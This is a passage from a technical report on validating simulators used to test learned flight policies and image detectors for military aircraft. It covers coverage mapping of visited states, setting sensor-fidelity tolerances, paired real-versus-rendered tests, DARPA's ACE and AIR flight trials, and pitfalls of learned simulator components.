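The aircraft makes ten decisions a second, so γ = 0.99 puts most of the weight on roughly the first half-minute. Scoring a whole 20-minute mission takes a γ of about 0.9999, which raises the multiplier to about 10,000. The same one-step error of 0.001 then allows a gap of 10 on a scale that stops at 1, so the bound does not rule out any possible gap.

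The bound is loose because it assumes a diverged flight never recovers, but an aircraft pushed off course by a gust usually steers back. It also treats a tiny displacement as a complete mismatch. If a deterministic simulator always places the aircraft one millimetre from its true position, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Other versions of the lemma measure error as a distance, but they must assume that nearby states lead to similar outcomes, which isn't true beside a hillside. The 0.099 figure is therefore unsuitable as an estimate of the gap in an accreditation report.

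The lemma is still useful for planning tests. Errors in states the policy never visits don't appear in the formula, however large they are. When a contractor retrains the policy, the average error changes even if the simulator doesn't, so the old measurement no longer applies. Brief visits can also matter a great deal. If the policy crosses one ridge per mission, in half a second, and the simulator is completely wrong there, the error affects 5 steps out of 12,000. The average error is then about 0.0004, which looks negligible. But multiplied by 10,000, it is large enough to allow for the loss of the whole mission, which half a second of violent turbulence could cause.

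The lemma covers only the score of a given policy. It can't show whether the simulator led training away from a better policy, as the imaginary rough air over the lakes did.

### Mapping the policy and filling the gaps

To find out which states the policy visits, the agency freezes the policy and flies it through, say, 1,000 simulated missions, with weather, terrain and radars in the proportions the agency expects in service. It records every state and command, which makes 12 million rows.

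Mapping the possible states is difficult mainly because there are so many. Dividing eight quantities into five bands each gives 390,625 cells. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet could easily number in the billions or trillions. But a policy usually visits only a small fraction of the cells. Analysts can rank the cells by how much flight time the policy spends in each, work down the list until they have accounted for 99% of the total, and then check the remaining cells for hazards, because 1% of a 20-minute flight is still 12 seconds.

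They then set the map beside the existing live data. Here is the invented result for one quantity:

| Clearance from terrain | Share of the policy's time | Live data available | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 200 metres | 12% | 30 hours | Compare now |
| 100 to 200 metres | 8% | 4 hours | Compare now |
| 60 to 100 metres | 20% | 6 minutes | Fly more |
| Under 60 metres | 60% | None | Fly, or find other evidence |

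The live data cover 95% of the range of clearances reasonably well, but the policy spends only 20% of its time in that part of the range. Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 requires a validation plan to describe how far live data will cover the operating range that analysts explore in simulation. A contractor could honestly answer "95%", so the agency should also ask what share of the policy's time the data cover.

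The available hours may also be less useful than they look, because one-step error depends on the command as well as the state. Thirty hours of gentle turns by a test pilot provide little evidence about the simulator's error under a policy that reverses the rudder twice a second.

The agency then flies in the regions with the least data, starting with those where the policy spends the most time or where an error would do the most damage. The policy can fly the aircraft, with safeguards, or an ordinary autopilot can take the aircraft to the region and repeat commands from the simulated log. The September guidebook describes a similar alternation, in which test teams run very large numbers of simulated tests and check them against a few accurate live tests by repeating identical tests in both settings.

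After each flight, analysts measure two kinds of error. For one-step error, they replay the recorded commands, resetting the simulator to the recorded state every tenth of a second. For whole-trajectory error, they start the simulator where the real flight started, let the policy fly the entire mission, and then compare clearance, radar warnings and outcome with those of the real flight.

Analysts need to check the simulator's errors over both single steps and whole flights. Suppose the simulator underestimates a downdraft by 0.2 metres per second squared. The altitude error after one step is a millimetre, which no instrument would pick up, and after 20 seconds with no correction it is 40 metres. The policy will probably correct some of that, and only a whole flight shows how much. But two errors can cancel over a whole flight, for example if the simulator has too little drag and too little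 thrust, and they would stop cancelling under a new policy that uses the throttle differently. One-step errors help analysts find the separate causes.

Real flights can also include states missing from the simulated log, such as the hard turn after reaching the target in the 2026 interception experiments. Analysts should map the live flights too and add any new region to the list.

The contractor then corrects the simulator with some of the new data and keeps the rest to check it. It retrains the policy, and the agency maps the visited states again. The retrained policy may avoid the ridges and fly below 60 metres only 2% of the time instead of 60%, but it may now hide from radar in narrow valleys where nobody has flown the aircraft. An agency with 40 live flights should therefore save some for later policies. It might use 15 on the first policy, 15 on the second and 10 on the version the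 contractor delivers.

This cycle is not guaranteed to end, since each retraining can send the policy into new states. The contractor can shorten it by deducting points in training whenever the simulated aircraft flies far from any state with live data. The policy then mostly stays where testers have checked the simulator, but gives up some good routes that nobody has checked yet.

### Regions that testers can't reach

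Some regions are too dangerous or expensive to fly in. Near the ridge, for example, a test flight that hits the turbulence may destroy the aircraft.

Testers can sometimes measure the environment without risking the system. Instruments on a mast, or a cheap, expendable drone, can record the wind 20 metres from a ridge. Testers can then check the simulator's wind model against those measurements, though errors the measurements missed may remain. They still need evidence of how the aircraft responds to that wind. Manual 5000.102 allows this kind of division where data are scarce. Analysts may break a simulation into parts and validate each part and the connections between them, using laboratory tests for some parts.

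The September guidebook also suggests using small, cheap stand-ins for the full system. The department warns that a stand-in may not behave like the real system in complex scenarios. In turbulence, for example, a gust that rolls a two-kilogram drone may barely move a two-tonne aircraft.

The May guidebook's Model Validation Level can be used to record how weak such substitutes are. It is a score from 0 to 9 that combines a simulation's agreement with reference data, how much of the intended use those data cover, and their authority. Expert judgment has an authority of 1, calculations from physics 2, field tests of a prototype 7 and real operations 9. The simulation can't score higher than its most authoritative reference. If the only evidence about air near ridges is a detailed airflow calculation, the simulator can score at most 2 for flight there, however closely the two agree.

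Models of foreign air defences are harder still to validate, because test ranges lack many of the real systems, especially the newest, and intelligence about those is incomplete. The guidebook classes this as knowledge uncertainty, which more simulated runs can't reduce. Analysts usually express it as an interval without probabilities. They can run the policy with the enemy radar's performance set to each end of the interval, but should map the visited states each time, since the policy may take different routes around a longer-range radar and leave the validated region.

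If testers still cannot validate the simulator in a region of states, the agency can exclude that region from the accreditation or require limits that keep the aircraft out of it.

### Air Combat Evolution and the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which included the simulated dogfights of 2020, is the best-known attempt to move a learned policy from a simulator into a military aircraft. The Washington Times (2024) reports, without citing a specific test record, that the agent that beat a human pilot in those dogfights had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. It may therefore have entered states that no pilot in training would, so the states it visited were probably a poor guide to those a rule-following successor would visit.

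In December 2022, four developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 with a safety pilot on board. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), they flew several flights over several days, varied the starting conditions and fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA skipped a planned earlier phase with smaller aircraft, which its programme manager said saved a year or more. The programme manager said that differences from the simulated results were to be expected, but the announcement doesn't identify which quantities differed or by how much.

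The testers then moved to harder conditions in stages. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Against a crewed F-16, the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the two aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart, so even a small error in simulated timing would have mattered. This approach resembles the coverage procedure, because each stage gives testers data close to the states they will enter next.

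The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. This shows that the team could revise its software quickly, but not how good the simulator was, because the published total doesn't separate corrections for simulator errors from new features, safety protections or ordinary bug fixes. If the changes altered how the agents flew, they also altered the states the agents visited, and data from the early flights may be weak evidence about the agents that flew in September.

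The X-62A flights against a real jet provide evidence about flight dynamics and control, but very little about whether simulated radar resembles real radar. Brigadier General James Valpiani, a later DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the agents had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations rather than live sensors.

The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won the 2023 dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it is unclear from DefenseScoop's quotation whether he meant flights or simulations. An accreditor would learn little from knowing the winner, and far more from a comparison of predicted and measured turn rates, separations and timing, sorted by how often the agents met each condition.

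### AIR and models that estimate their own uncertainty

DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), covers fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. One of its two technical areas is to create fast, accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve automatically with more data (DARPA, *AIR*). European Security & Defence (2024) reports that BAE Systems is using machine learning to improve simulations of sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons for the programme.

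A model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction would help with coverage. A common way to build one is to train several copies on the same flight data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so analysts can schedule test flights in the states that the policy visits often and where the predictions differ most. DARPA's page doesn't specify which method its teams use. Any method based on disagreement can miss errors that all the copies share. If none of them includes turbulence behind ridges, they will all predict calm air there.

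AIR's live flights have only just begun. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 fitted with a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. The agents had trained through thousands of hours of simulation. Valpiani says that these aircraft, unlike the X-62A, give the agents the same sensors and incomplete information that pilots have. The flights will test the simulated sensors for the first time in the two programmes, and will probably expose errors that perfect information hid. Neither the announcement nor Valpiani's interview compares simulated and real performance.

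Some related research is still done entirely in simulation. Li and Castor, in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, studied whether machine learning could predict the outcomes of simulated two-against-two engagements between AIR agents. A good predictor could help testers choose which engagements to fly, but it can't show that the simulated outcomes are right.

The published plan starts with dogfights, moves to one-against-one engagements at growing distances, then to two against two and finally four against four. Describing each aircraft's position and velocity takes six numbers, so a duel takes 12 and a four-against-four fight takes 48. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for all 48 would take about 281 trillion runs. Testers will have to choose a tiny fraction of those runs, and a log of where the agents fly is the most practical guide.

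## Setting sensor fidelity from what the perception model is sensitive to

Flight logs show where the reconnaissance aircraft's camera will be, but not how accurately the renderer has to draw the view from there. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense asks only that a simulation for testing a machine-learning model alone mimic the model's real inputs "with some degree of realism". A programme can set a numerical requirement by measuring which image errors change the detector's output, and by how much, and so avoid paying for detail that does not affect the output.

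### Why realistic images can mislead a detector

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a Dutch road junction in a game engine for *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, with street lights, wet-road reflections and motion blur. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence partly funded the work. The researchers ran two sizes of YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf detector, on 60 real frames and 1,000 rendered ones in each of four conditions. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding and correctly naming vehicles.

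| Detector and images | Daylight | Daylight, rain | Night | Night, rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small detector, real | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Small detector, simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Large detector, real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Large detector, simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Fokkinga and colleagues thought their images looked realistic to the human eye, but the small detector scored 28 points lower on the rendered night scenes than on the real ones. In the real videos, darkness alone hardly affected scores, but they dropped when it rained at night. In the rendered videos, darkness caused nearly all of the drop and rain caused none, so an evaluator with only the simulator would have run the live tests on dry nights.

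Some of the gap comes from differences in traffic rather than rendering. The simulated scenes had a higher proportion of trucks than the real ones, and the detectors often missed the simulated trucks or misclassified them as cars. The real scenes were also more cluttered.

A detector may depend on details that people ignore, such as image grain. Simulators often omit these details, according to the review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), which lists heat, rounding and interference among the sources of noise in real sensors.

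### Why crude simulations can be good enough

For *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021), Ngo, Bauer and Resch drove cars on a proving ground, recorded their exact positions and replayed the drives in simulation with three radar models. The crudest model detected every car in its field of view, with no measurement errors, and spread radar points evenly around each car's outline. The second was trained on real measurements, and the third traced radar beams through a virtual copy of the site.

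The same tracking software processed the real and simulated radar points. In a test where one car drove a figure of eight, the boxes the tracker drew from the crude model's data overlapped the boxes from real data by 0.545, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap for the other two models was about 0.35.

The crude model's raw data were much less realistic. Of the three models, its points lay furthest from the real ones and its velocities were the least accurate. It was still the best of the three for testing how well this tracker estimates a car's outline, but a bad choice for testing software that relies on velocity. Ngo and colleagues averaged all their measures with equal weights, which gave the crude model the worst overall score in this test, but they accept that the weights should depend on the use.

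*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several vehicle companies, reports that engineers found some simulators adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. The reconnaissance aircraft may likewise need one simulator for its manoeuvre policy and another for its detector.

### Turning a loss in detection into a tolerance

Testers can find out which image properties the detector is sensitive to by degrading real images by known amounts. They freeze the detector and collect, say, 2,000 real images that each show one vehicle. They measure recall, the share of vehicles the detector finds, on the original images and again after changing one factor at a time.

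| Factor | Change to the real images | Check on the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | Shrink the brightness difference between vehicle and background | Photograph and render the same painted panels |
| Blur | Smooth the image by a known width | Compare the width of a sharp edge in both |
| Noise | Add random variation to each pixel | Compare repeated images of a plain grey panel |
| Range | Shrink the vehicle to fewer pixels | Compare its size in pixels at surveyed distances |
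| Weather | Add haze of a known density | Compare how contrast fades with distance |
| Thermal signature, for infrared cameras | Reduce the temperature difference between vehicle and ground | Compare with readings from a calibrated thermal camera |

Suppose that recall falls by 0.8 percentage points for each 0.1 pixel of blur error, the difference between the blur in the simulated image and in the real one. The test agency decides that errors in the renderer may shift the measured recall by at most 2 points. The largest blur error it can accept is then

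2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.25 pixels.

That is the tolerance for blur. If a sharp edge is 0.9 pixels wide in the real camera's images and 0.6 pixels wide in the rendered ones, the 0.3-pixel error is too large and the renderer fails.

Testers can easily get this measurement wrong because the real images already contain some blur. With Gaussian blur, the usual kind, the squares of the widths add, so applying a 0.1-pixel filter to an image whose blur is 0.9 pixels wide increases the width to only about 0.906 pixels. Reaching 1.0 pixels takes a filter about 0.44 pixels wide. If testers mistake the filter's width for the change in blur, they will think the detector is far less sensitive than it is and set a tolerance that is much too loose.

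Smoothing an image also cuts its random pixel noise, to about 28% of the original level for a blur of one pixel. Lens blur in a real camera does not have this effect, because the sensor adds noise after the lens has blurred the scene. Testers have to put the lost noise back, or they will measure the effect of a blurrier and cleaner image that the camera would never produce.

The 2,000 images should be the same ones before and after each change. Suppose that after a change the detector misses 50 vehicles it had found and finds 10 it had missed. The net loss is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. With two different sets of 2,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and a 2-point loss would be hard to tell from chance. Neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical, so 2,000 of them would provide much less evidence than these figures suggest.

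An average can hide large losses on the vehicles that matter most. If the two-thirds of vehicles that are close lose 0.2 points of recall per 0.1 pixel of error, and the distant third lose 2 points, the average loss is still 0.8. With a 2-point loss allowed, the tolerance is a full pixel for close vehicles but 0.1 pixel for distant ones. A renderer with an error of 0.2 pixels would therefore pass on average but fail at the ranges where a reconnaissance aircraft does most of its work. The agency should set separate tolerances for each range band, and also for false alarms, which recall doesn't measure.

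Thermal signature is harder to reduce to one number. A truck's heat depends on how recently its engine ran, and on the sun and wind. A detector may rely on a hot bonnet, so a renderer that gets the average temperature right but spreads the heat evenly could still cause detection errors. Testers should change the temperature of each part of the vehicle separately, starting with the engine and exhaust.

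Adding weather effects to photographs is itself a form of simulation. If testers add haze to clear photographs with the same formula the renderer uses, any errors in that formula will appear in both sets of images, so testers need at least some photographs taken in real haze.

The contractor can partly meet the agency's tolerances by fitting the simulated sensor to the real one. *VisionSIM* (2026) adjusted a simulated depth sensor until its raw measurements matched those of a specific real device, and the simulated depth then closely followed the real depth. Fitting corrects errors in the simulated sensor but not in the simulated scene. Testers also need captures that were not used in the fitting to check the result.

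### When factors interact

The 0.25-pixel tolerance assumes that blur is the only error. If the rendered noise is also wrong, and that alone uses 1 point of the budget, only 1 point is left for blur and the tolerance falls to 0.125 pixels.

That calculation assumes that the two losses simply add, but blur and noise usually make each other worse. Blur spreads a distant truck over more pixels and makes it fainter, so noise hides it more easily. Suppose the loss in points is

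8b + n + 8bn,

where b is the blur error in pixels and n is the noise error in brightness levels. With b = 0.25 and n = 1, blur alone costs 2 points and noise alone costs 1, but together they cost 5. With the noise error fixed at 1, the blur tolerance that keeps the loss within 2 points is 0.0625 pixels, a quarter of the original figure.

The same effect appears in Fokkinga and colleagues' real videos. The small detector lost 3 points from darkness and 2 from rain in daylight, but 14 from rain at night. The large detector lost 3, 0 and 18 points in the same conditions. These are small samples of different traffic, so the exact figures are unreliable, but nobody could have predicted the loss in nighttime rain from the other two.

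Testers can search for interactions between factors without more flights. Six factors at three levels each give 729 combinations, and running 2,000 images through each takes about 8 hours on a computer that processes 50 images a second. A quicker check is to measure the renderer's actual error in every factor, apply all the errors to the real images at once, and see whether recall changes by more than 2 points.

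This check works only for errors that make an image worse. The contractor's renderer draws edges too crisply. Testers can't reliably sharpen a real photograph to match, but they can blur the rendered images until the edges match the camera's and measure how much simulated recall falls.

The method also assumes that the detector reacts to a factor in the same way in real and rendered images. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) tested this for occlusion. It cut one car out of a real photograph, laid it over another car by increasing amounts, and compared the effect on a model with that of the same overlaps in synthetic images. The average rank correlation was 0.91, so the overlap levels ranked in much the same order by their effect in both kinds of image. Rank correlation doesn't establish that the effects were the same size, and a tolerance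 depends on their size.

### The paired test

Tolerances cover only the listed factors, but a paired test can catch others. Testers park vehicles at surveyed positions, photograph them from the air, and record the camera's position, the sun and the weather. They then render the same scene, run the same frozen detector on both images and compare the results for each vehicle.

Here is an invented result for 400 vehicles:

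| | Found in the rendered image | Missed in the rendered image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in the real image | 270 | 50 |
| Missed in the real image | 54 | 26 |

Recall is similar on the real images (80%) and the rendered ones (81%), but the detector gives the same result in both for only 296 vehicles, or 74%. If the two sets of results were unrelated, they would still match for about 69%. Of the 76 vehicles that the detector missed in simulation, it found 50 in the real images. If the test agency used the simulated misses to choose its live flights, about two-thirds of those flights would go to places where the detector works.

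The detector's results can differ between two photographs of the same scene taken a second apart. Testers should photograph each scene twice, because the agreement between the detector's results on the two photographs is the most they can reasonably expect between a photograph and its rendering.

*SaLF* (2025) uses the same idea to evaluate neural rendering, which learns to redraw a recorded scene from real sensor data. The evaluation ran a driving system on real and simulated versions of 187 highway sequences, then compared its detections, its predicted paths for other vehicles, and the endpoints of its own five-second plans. On all three measures, the paper's renderer matched the real results more closely than UniSim, an earlier neural renderer. A good match on recorded drives is weaker evidence of accuracy for views the vehicle never recorded, and the renderer is a learned component that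 needs its own validation.

Comparing detections in real video directly with detections in its rendered copy also avoids a problem with labels. Fokkinga and colleagues tested their detectors on KITTI, a set of real driving videos, and on Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy. In one crowded scene, the small detector scored 0.70 on the real video and 0.55 on the copy. But the people who labelled the real video had skipped many partly hidden cars, so the detector lost points for finding them, while the renderer had labelled such cars automatically. The large detector had 3,028 detections counted as false in the real version of that scene and 913 in the copy. Some cars in the real videos were also missing from the copy.

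Paired tests can detect differences too small to matter. On a forest road, the large detector scored 0.86 on the real video and 0.88 on the copy. An unpaired test found no significant difference, but a paired test found a highly significant one. An agency that tolerates a 2-point difference should check whether the data rule out a larger one, rather than reject a renderer because the difference is statistically significant.

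### The right answer for the wrong reason

A detector can find the same object in a photograph and a rendered image by using different evidence. It might find a truck in the photograph by its shadow and in the rendered image by its crisp edges. The results would agree in sunlight but could differ under cloud, when the truck casts no clear shadow.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to test whether a perception model relies on the same evidence in real and synthetic images. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift a model's output by a set amount, and treated the changed pixels as the evidence the model had relied on. They then compared maps of these pixels between 96 real road images and synthetic versions from ten image generators, for three frozen models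 that estimate steering angle, drivable area and lane lines.

Agreement in the outputs gave almost no indication of agreement in the evidence. On 60 more pairs, from scenes the generators had not trained on, the rank correlation between the two kinds of agreement was between −0.07 and −0.02 for all three models.

This is a reason not to rely on agreement alone, but the maps aren't ready to be an accreditation criterion. Computing them a second way changed the ranking of the generators for two of the three models, and Safaei and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. A test team could use the maps to pick out suspicious pairs for an engineer to examine.

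### Distances between image sets

Paired images are expensive, so programmes often compute summary statistics for a set of real images and a set of rendered ones, then report how far apart the two summaries are. For example, *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the visual style of two sets. Its metric correctly rates Virtual KITTI 2 as more realistic than the original Virtual KITTI, and matches human perception better than older image-quality scores do.

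An image distance metric that matches human perception is useful for choosing a dataset, but an accreditor needs to know how the images affect the detector. The distance may be large because of the colour of the sky, which the detector ignores, or small despite a fault in the few pixels that cover a faraway truck. Nor can the accreditor convert a distance of, say, 12 into points of recall without running the detector.

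Safaei and colleagues found that reproducing rendered images more closely did not always bring closer agreement with real images. The generator whose pictures came closest to the rendered images it was meant to reproduce had the worst agreement with real images on drivable area, with an overlap of 0.38. The generator with the largest pixel errors, whose pictures were visibly wrong, had the best, at 0.58, though its pictures did worse on steering angle. *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Images for Camera Object Detection Model* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that image quality alone is a limited guide to improving a simulator and that meeting the requirements of the test matters more.

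Analysts can also compare the detector's internal features, the numbers its layers compute before producing a result. This at least uses the detector itself, but it still doesn't measure the effect on detections, because later layers may cancel a difference in earlier ones.

*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) offers a compromise for programmes that can't afford pairs of real and simulated images. The method searches a real and a simulated dataset for subsets with similar content and compares how a detector performs on them. For the aircraft, this could mean comparing all the real and rendered images of single trucks on bare ground at about 3 kilometres. The comparison can show that the detector does worse on one set, but not which individual vehicles it would have missed in both.

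Distances between image sets are most useful as a warning. If a new batch of rendered images is suddenly further from the real ones than the last batch was, someone should find out why before using the new batch.

### Night, fog and rain

Much of the public work on paired tests comes from the car industry. For *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms* (2020), Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues built one scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran a production detector on all the videos and compared the scores.

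In later work, Reway added radar and moving scenarios and recorded more than two hours of real and simulated driving. He fed the simulation to the system in two ways, either by sending artificial signals through the air to the real sensors or by injecting data directly from a computer, which skipped the sensors' front end. The gap between simulation and reality was consistently smaller with the real sensors. He concluded that daytime tests could justifiably move to simulation, but tests in bad weather still need real drives until the weather models improve.

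Simulated performance in those tests was mostly worse than real performance. Fokkinga and colleagues found the same in all eight comparisons at their junction, but at one busy KITTI intersection the small detector scored 0.64 in simulation and 0.57 in reality. An accreditor therefore can't assume that a simulation will underestimate real performance.

Testers can also keep part of the real scene. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation with mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements. Camera images with obstacles had a structural similarity to real ones of 0.21 in pure simulation and 0.93 in mixed reality, where 1 means identical. The error in the laser scanner's data fell by more than 60% in mixed reality. The aircraft's contractor could insert rendered trucks into real aerial photographs, which would leave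 only the trucks and their shadows to validate. The similarity scores don't measure detections, though, so the contractor would still need a paired test.

### Tolerances belong to one trained model

Every tolerance above came from one frozen detector. At the junction Fokkinga and colleagues studied, the simulation understated the small detector's score on rainy nights by 15 points and the large one's by 2. Both detectors are versions of YOLOv8, pretrained on the same dataset and tested on the same images. An agency with a 5-point budget would have rejected the simulation for the small detector and accepted it for the large one.

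Retraining can have the same effect. Suppose the contractor adds hazy photographs to the training set. The new detector loses only 0.3 points per 0.1 pixel of blur error, so its blur tolerance widens to about 0.67 pixels. But it now relies more on fine texture, and the renderer's noise error causes a loss of 2.5 points instead of 1, so the unchanged renderer now fails. The degraded images can be saved and run again on each new version, so renewing the tolerances takes little more than computer time, but the paired scenes may need new photographs if the detector has started to use something nobody recorded.

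The agency could build in a margin by training several detectors from different random starting points and adopting the strictest tolerance for each factor. That protects against random differences between training runs, but not against a change in the training data, because all the detectors learned from the old set.

Setting tolerances is harder when the renderer also supplies the training images. The contractor needs a tolerance before it builds the renderer, but it has no detector to measure until it has trained one. A detector trained on overly crisp images will also probably be more sensitive to blur than one trained on photographs. The contractor can start with a detector trained on whatever real images exist, set provisional tolerances from it, and measure them again on the first detector trained with the renderer. If the new tolerances are much tighter, the second detector has probably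 learned to depend on something that the renderer draws wrongly.

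## Validating simulators that contain learned components

A contractor that can't bring its renderer within those tolerances by hand may switch to one trained on real footage. Machine learning can also model airflow, sensors and enemy behaviour, and in some recent simulators a single learned model is the entire simulator. Learned components tend to be accurate near their training data and unreliable away from it, and their output doesn't show which is the case. The policy under test has the same weakness, so testers can easily mistake an error in the simulator for an error in the policy, or the reverse.

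### How each kind fails

A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow model. The detailed airflow computation is too slow for training, but the contractor could run it for 2,000 combinations of wind and terrain and fit a neural network to the results. NASA (2026), in the handbook that accompanies its modelling standard, warns that a surrogate takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the model behind it and adds some of its own. If the detailed computation smooths out small gusts, the surrogate will too. The surrogate may also be inaccurate between the 2,000 cases, particularly where the flow changes abruptly, because a fitted network tends to smooth over sudden changes.

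Neural renderers are usually most accurate near the path along which the scene was recorded. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of a driving policy, uses three simulators that render reconstructed real scenes along whatever path the policy takes, which can be far from the recorded one. If the contractor filmed a village from the south and the policy approaches from the north, the renderer has to generate the north-facing walls without footage of them.

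Some learned components control the opponents and traffic in a simulation. Without them, other vehicles often replay a recording, as in *Lao Siji*'s tests on one of the three simulators, so a driver the policy cuts off carries on as if nothing had happened. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that driving benchmarks range from ones where the policy plans once and nothing responds to ones with fully reactive traffic. Learned traffic does respond, but it was trained on recordings in which drivers are seldom cut off.

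A world model replaces the whole simulator. Given recent camera images and the policy's command, it generates the next images, often without a separate physics model. Objects can appear or vanish, and a command may not have the effect it would have in reality. World models are particularly weak on rare events. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving model trained on about 12.6 million samples of general, driving and robot footage, but only about 78,000 chosen to show physical cause and effect, such as collisions.

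### Data the simulator has already seen

Manual 5000.102 forbids validating a simulation with data "used to create, fit, or train it". This matters more for a learned component than for a formula with one adjustable number, because a large network can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still predict new cases badly. "Create" arguably also covers data from flights that engineers used only to choose between versions, since those flights shaped the result too.

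The Department of Defense doesn't say in the manual how to divide the data, but its May 2025 guidebook is more specific about surrogates, which the department calls metamodels. The department recommends a training set to build the model, a screening set to add to the training set where needed, and an evaluation set to test predictions on unseen cases. A surrogate that does much better on its training set than on the others is probably overfitting. All three sets come from the slower simulation, so passing shows only that the surrogate matches that simulation. Somebody still has to compare the simulation with the real air.

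The manual also calls for feeding live data back into the simulation as they arrive, which leaves fewer flights for validation. Once engineers refit the wind surrogate to flight 12, they can't use that flight to validate the new version. If they use 25 of the 40 live flights for refitting, 15 remain, and the standard error of a measured success rate near 80% rises from about 6 percentage points to about 10.

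Analysts should hold out whole scenarios rather than single frames. At 50 metres per second and ten frames a second, the camera moves 5 metres between frames. If the contractor holds out every tenth frame, the renderer can easily reconstruct each missing image because it has trained on images taken 5 metres to either side. Holding out whole flights is better, and holding out whole valleys and kinds of weather is better still. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real robot performance on four tasks, but the 20 starting positions for each task came from the simulator's own training distribution. The correlations are useful to a developer comparing policies on familiar tasks, but they are weak evidence about new ones.

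A subtler leak occurs when the policy and the simulator learned from the same recordings. Suppose the contractor has 80 recorded flights over the same hills, in four groups of 20, and uses some groups to train the detector and some to train a neural renderer. All the figures are invented:

| Which models trained on the flights | Recall on real images | Recall on rendered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
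| Detector and renderer | 92% | 92% |
| Detector only | 92% | 90% |
| Renderer only | 78% | 77% |
| Neither | 78% | 70% |

On flights that both the renderer and the detector trained on, the renderer appears to have no error. On flights new to both, it understates the detector's recall by 8 points. The "detector only" flights comply with the wording of Manual 5000.102 because the renderer did not train on them, but the error measured on them is only 2 points, since a detector that has memorised a truck can recognise it even in a bad picture.

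Manual 5000.101 closes this gap for the detector, because its independent test set must not share any data with the detector's training set. Only the "neither" flights satisfy both manuals. But Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, so if the contractor had pretrained the manoeuvre policy on recorded flights, neither manual would clearly prohibit using those flights to validate the simulator.

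A world model's training data may be impossible to list, because developers usually start from a general video generator trained on enormous amounts of footage. NASA warns that even "open" models often come without their training data, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible. The simplest remedy is to fly the validation flights after the contractor has frozen both the simulator and the policy, so that neither can have been trained on the flight data.

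### What NASA expects

NASA (2024) revised its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, to assess a model's capability separately from the credibility of particular results. This separation suits learned policies, because retraining a policy can change the credibility of its results while the simulator stays the same.

In the 2026 handbook, NASA applies the standard to learned models that predict how a real system will respond. It asks analysts to document where the training data came from and how they built the model, and to measure performance on independent data. NASA considers data preparation perhaps the most significant evidence. Analysts should show that there were enough data to fit every parameter, that the data included abnormal conditions, that they checked for coincidental patterns, and that the data weren't "too clean" for a model that will receive noisy inputs. If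 an accreditor read the condition about parameters literally, few large video models could meet it.

The standard binds a NASA project only where a directive cites it, and it doesn't bind the Department of Defense. NASA's software assurance guidance is more cautious and recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. The handbook from the European space standards body ECSS (2024) classifies machine-learning failures, and a test team could use that classification as a checklist.

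### Alarms, long runs and repeats

A learned component should flag inputs outside the range it was fitted to. It has to check inputs in combination, because each one can be within its range when the combination is not in the data. For example, the flight data may cover speeds from 40 to 80 metres per second and clearances from 50 to 500 metres, but contain no flight at 80 metres per second with 50 metres of clearance. The check should measure how far the combination is from the nearest training data, or how much several separately trained copies of the model disagree. Testers should try it on cases they know to be outside the range before they treat unflagged runs as within it. The agency can then count flagged runs as unresolved, as it did for flight near ridges.

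Long runs are harder to simulate accurately than short ones because a learned component often receives its own output as its next input. Suppose a surrogate adds an error of 1 centimetre to the aircraft's position at each step, and each step also increases the existing error by 1% because the displaced aircraft encounters slightly different airflow. After 10 seconds (100 steps), the error is 1.7 metres. After a minute, it is about 390 metres, unless the policy's steering corrects some of it.

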